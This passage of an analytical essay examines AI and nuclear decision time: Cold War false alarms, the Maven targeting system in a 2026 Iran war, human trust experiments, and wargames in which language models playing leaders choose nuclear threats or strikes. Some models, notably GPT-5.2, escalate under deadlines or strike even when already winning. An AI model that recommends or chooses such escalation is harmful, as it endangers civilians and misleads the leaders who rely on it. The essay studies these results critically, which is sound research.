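People can also react to each other's reactions, but more slowly. After the false alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that such an error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with their own, setting off a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official would not rule it out, according to the National Security Archive, but no such chain reaction is on the public record.

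A flash war is more plausible where weapons act quickly and commanders have already let machines make some responses on their own. Cyber operations meet these conditions best, because an automated defence could detect an intrusion and strike back within seconds. Drone swarms and short-range air defences also meet them, especially where opposing forces are close together. The Patriot cases show how little time a crew may have even when only one side's machine is involved.

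Such a clash could reach the nuclear level in several steps. Suppose an automated cyber defence disables the network an intrusion came from, which also carries missile-warning data. The other side's leaders lose part of their warning system and cannot tell whether this was an accident or the start of an attack. They disperse their mobile missiles, and their rival detects the movement and raises its alert level. People would control these later steps and could stop them, but they would be more suspicious and, as in the earlier Bayesian example, more likely to believe a false alarm.

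### Maven and the war with Iran

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up real operations comes from the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for intelligence and targeting. It combines satellite images, drone video and other data on one map, uses AI to mark possible targets and suggests which forces could strike them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, describes how a user can select a target, compare weapons and order the strike without leaving the program.

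Before 2026 the main evidence came from exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reported that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 Iraq war. Army leaders hoped eventually to make 1,000 decisions an hour to strike or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

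The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, tested the system on a far larger scale. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* collects several of the figures on speed, most of them from the armed forces.

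| Figure | Who supplied it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 staff do the work of over 2,000 | Probasco, who interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors | Labour, in exercises |
| Ten times faster with image recognition, and a further five times with language models | An anonymous official, in a book cited by CSIS | Targeting speed |
| More than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours | Press reports, cited by The Washington Institute | Strikes, in war |
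| More than 13,000 targets in 38 days | US Central Command, cited by The Washington Institute | Strikes, in war |
| Hours or days cut to seconds | Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command | Unspecified processes |
| 20–30 minutes cut to 2–3 seconds | Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command | Sending threat intelligence to cockpits |

Parts of the work almost certainly became much faster, but these figures don't show how much AI shortened targeting overall. A smaller staff does not necessarily decide sooner. The number of strikes on the first day also depends on aircraft, missiles and how many targets planners had prepared before the war. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Cooper, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), described the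 opening assault as nearly "double the scale" of the one on Iraq in 2003. The two comparisons probably use different baselines. Over the 38 days, strikes averaged about 340 targets a day, a third of the opening rate.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Cooper as also saying that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. But witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

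On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, by O'Connor's figures. Klare puts the toll above 170. US officials have told reporters that American forces were responsible, and media reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so it is still unclear how much AI contributed. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI could speed up such errors.

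The war gives mixed support to the argument that fast conventional campaigns push nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons ready for quick use. That argument depends on leaders fearing a rapid defeat, and rapid targeting did not bring one, since Iran was still fighting almost nine months later. But the first day's strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Leaders of nuclear-armed states who worry about decapitation could reasonably take that as a warning, even if they expect their forces to survive. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war is not evidence of what such leaders would do next.

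### Gaps in the record

Researchers know about these cases because a government released documents, a witness talked or people died. The National Security Archive's 2012 release revealed a false alert from May 1980 that the public had not known about. Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD had kept no records of false messages from its own computers before June 1980, although its spokesmen guessed that there were two or three a year. Russia has published far less, and almost nothing is available on warning errors in China, India or Pakistan. The rate of false alarms is therefore unknown.

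There have also been too few serious alarms to show that human judgement is reliable. If each of the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980 had carried a one in three chance of leading to a nuclear launch, there would still have been about a 20% chance that all four ended safely. The real risk was surely much lower, but the safe outcomes alone cannot prove it. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same alarms could have been more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

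No public case involves modern AI in nuclear warning. The computers behind the 1979 and 1983 false alarms ran older, rule-based programs, and the officers who overruled the computers had reasons to distrust them. Maven uses modern AI, but unlike nuclear warning crews, its users can often check the results afterwards with drones or satellites.

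## Experiments and simulated crises

With no real cases to study, researchers have simulated crises in which volunteers act on advice from an AI system, or language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the national leaders. None of these studies varies only the decision time, so their evidence on time pressure is indirect.

### Identifying aircraft in seconds

The largest experiment tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023) asked them to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's, judging by the shape of its wings and tail. After five untimed practice rounds, participants played ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from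 an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The chance of changing an answer on the AI's advice was 20% among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. The complete beginners were relatively sceptical, whereas Horowitz's three stages of trust begin with over-trust.

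In the harder rounds, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often on the AI's advice, and about 4 points more often on a human's. Time pressure may not explain these increases, because the study's measure of difficulty combined the time limit with how much of the aircraft was hidden, and the harder rounds always came last. Relying more on an adviser may also be sensible when an important feature is completely hidden.

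For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Their analysis of errors covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Outcome in the easier rounds | Cadets | Public |
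|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where the advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their own answer despite correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The figures in the second row are about double those in the first because the first row includes the rounds in which the AI was right, roughly half the total, when nobody could make this mistake. The second row also adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. On either measure, the cadets showed less than half as much automation bias as the public.

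The third row, the study's measure of algorithm aversion, is probably misleading in suggesting that the two groups were equally averse. The totals match all the easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include many in which the AI agreed with the participant and there was nothing to reject. During practice, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%. If both groups did about as well in the easier rounds, the cadets rejected correct advice about half the time when it contradicted them, and the public about four times in five. This rough estimate suggests that the cadets may have been better at accepting good advice as well as at rejecting bad advice.

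Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, but this made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the cadets' better judgement. They cannot prove it, because the public took the survey three years earlier and came from nine countries, while the cadets were volunteers who knew more about AI. The cadets were also students identifying pictures, with no lives at stake.

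### An AI that recommends a nuclear strike

A smaller experiment more closely resembled a nuclear warning situation. Tao, in *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, put 113 people through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. That is slightly less than the shortest published estimate of a president's decision time.

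One group had no AI. The other two saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from a language model trained on military data, though the experimenter had written it. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI was reliable throughout for one of these two groups, but for the other it failed badly once, rating a plainly low-risk crisis as high-risk.

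In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look alarming, but the AI estimated a 67% chance of attack and recommended a preemptive strike. In the group with the reliable AI, 31.4% launched a strike, compared with 8.8% of those without AI and 9.1% of those who had seen the AI fail.

The AI had based its assessment on the same 25 indicators that participants could read for themselves, so its warning should not have counted as independent evidence, as in the earlier Bayesian example. Many participants seem to have treated it as independent evidence after only four good results. The group that had seen the AI fail did not, which supports the case for training warning crews on realistic errors.

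The groups were small, though. The percentages fit groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, which would mean that 11, 3 and 4 people launched. At that size, the true difference in launch rates between having a reliable AI and having none could plausibly be from about 5 to 41 percentage points. About two-thirds of participants had no significant relevant expertise, and the experiment tested only one crisis.

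It is also debatable how much of the effect was automation bias. The AI had just been right four times in a row, and people might have followed a trusted human analyst just as readily, but no group received the same advice from one. In the aircraft task, cadets were about equally likely to change their answers whether the advice came from a human or an AI.

Tao writes that the bias could be smaller in a real crisis, because leaders might think more carefully when millions of lives are at stake. It could also be larger, because stress could make it harder to think and years of good performance could build more trust than four correct answers. All participants had 105 seconds, so the experiment cannot show whether more time would have led fewer people to launch.

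### Language models with a deadline

The most discussed evidence on deadlines comes from a simulation in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which AI models played both sides of a nuclear crisis. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash acted as leaders of two fictional powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

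On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from that intention. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models received descriptions of them without numbers. For analysis, Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000. A limited nuclear strike is 450, for example, and all-out nuclear war is 1,000.

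Nine games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 ended after 12 to 20 turns, and whichever side held more territory then won. A side could also win earlier by taking enough territory. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between the two kinds of game. The median of the highest levels it reached in each game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
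|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

The win figures exclude games that models played against themselves. The deadline effect is mainly a finding about GPT-5.2, since the averages for Claude and Gemini hardly changed. GPT-5.2's reasoning sometimes refers to the deadline directly. When it was losing a contest over mineral deposits on the last turn, it wrote that there was "no future turn to recover" and chose a limited nuclear strike.

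The scale makes the results sound more violent than they were. A level of 175 means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. A level of 900 lies between a threat to destroy major cities (850) and a final warning (950), both of which rank above an actual limited strike. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, but his measure counts every action at 450 or above, which would include these threats. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the simulation randomly turned some nuclear actions into more extreme ones to represent accidents. It had chosen 950 in one game and 725, a campaign of several tactical strikes, in the other. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war, and it did so once.

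Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. The games without deadlines were about alliances and the rise of a new power, while those with deadlines included a threat to the regime's survival and a feared nuclear attack. According to the instructions for the feared-attack scenario, whoever struck first would probably survive, and success required "decisive nuclear action". GPT-5.2 chose its 950 in this scenario on turn 5, ten turns before the deadline. The warning of an imminent attack probably explains that choice better than the deadline does.

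The contest over minerals is a cleaner test because its instructions did not urge nuclear use. GPT-5.2's peaks there were 450 and 725, well above its usual level in games without a deadline but below its peaks in the more frightening scenarios. The winner-takes-all prize could also have raised them. The mix of opponents differed too, since GPT-5.2 played Gemini five times with a deadline but only once without one.

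Payne thinks the deadline still mattered, because the models behaved consistently across scenarios. He also mentions early rounds of the feared-attack scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back. Comparing those rounds with the ones that had a deadline would help show its effect, but they do not appear to be among the 21 games. King's College London's summary, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), says the model escalated once "explicit deadlines were introduced", which makes the study sound more like a controlled test of deadlines than it was.

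The deadlines also limited the number of turns, but a model could reason for as long on its last turn as on its first. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about how a president would act with six minutes to assess a warning. It is more relevant to a leader who thinks this is the last chance to avoid defeat, which is the fear behind Horowitz's argument about fast conventional wars. The rules added to that pressure by giving territory to whichever side acted more forcefully.

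### Related tests of AI models

Two studies from August 2026 suggest which parts of the result are likely to hold up. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy. They presented the escalation scenarios with and without two sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Adding those sentences raised by 4.2 percentage points the share of GPT-5.2's answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

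The small increase is some evidence that alarming language alone does not explain GPT-5.2's behaviour in Payne's games. The evidence is weak because answering a single question is very different from playing a long game that the model may be losing. None of the added wording concerned time.

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. On the escalation questions, GPT-5.2 gave the same answer all five times in only 47% of cases. A single game can therefore be unrepresentative, and GPT-5.2 played only eight games with a deadline in Payne's simulation. All eight models in Jensen's study chose actual nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers on escalation. The high rates of nuclear use in Payne's simulation may therefore be largely due to its rules.

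In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians and said that the country's leaders expected to win. GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear strike in 93% to 100% of runs, even when its side was already certain to win.

Other models were more selective. With English instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when its side was losing but never when it was level or ahead. When the sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs with English instructions but only 17% with Japanese ones. A recommendation that depends this much on language is a poor basis for a nuclear decision. Touchent tested only the last round, so it is unknown whether the models would launch as often in earlier rounds.

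Researchers including Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The more realistic danger is that a leader follows a model's recommendation to strike, as almost a third of one group did in Tao's experiment.

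### Giving up time on purpose

Leaders may also choose to have less time to decide in order to make their threats more believable. In *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more credible. They ran survey experiments with British members of parliament and the public, using an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia. Respondents found automated threats more credible than threats that left the launch to people. Payne notes that this advantage comes from reducing human control. A threat is harder to dismiss as a bluff if a machine will launch under set conditions and the leader can no longer change their mind.

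This gives a state a reason to shorten or even abolish its decision window even if its sensors are fast and its missiles are secure. It is in tension with Reiter's argument that leaders avoid tying their own hands, though they could both be true if leaders see the advantage but consider it too dangerous to use. The survey measured how people judge such a threat, not whether they would make one. The threat works only if the enemy knows about the system.

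More credible threats may not make a crisis safer. In Payne's simulation, two copies of Claude judged each other highly credible but reached the nuclear level by turn 4. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also judged each other's signals credible, and played all 40 turns without a nuclear strike. The outcome depended on what each side credibly intended to do. This evidence comes from just two games between machines, but automated threats could also be credible without making a crisis safer if both sides adopted them.

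*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider et al., 2023) describes a game in which 580 people faced a crisis involving cyberattacks on nuclear command and control. Players who learned that their own systems were vulnerable did not rush to strike first, but the vulnerability did encourage pre-delegation and automation. This supports Horowitz's claim that states unsure of their ability to retaliate will take more risks with automation, although the game did not test AI or shorter decision times.

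### Changing only the time

A fairly simple experiment could test the effect of time alone. Researchers could give everyone the same warning data and AI advice, then randomly assign some people two minutes to decide and others ten. Half of each group could also receive an independent radar report after two minutes. This would show whether people use extra time to question the AI, and whether extra time helps when no new information arrives.

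The experiment would need far more people than Tao's. If 31% of participants launched with ten minutes to decide and 41% with two, researchers would need about 360 people in each time group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about ten times as many as saw the reliable AI in Tao's study. Officers and officials with experience of nuclear procedures would be the most useful participants, but few are available, and they would still know that the crisis was simulated.
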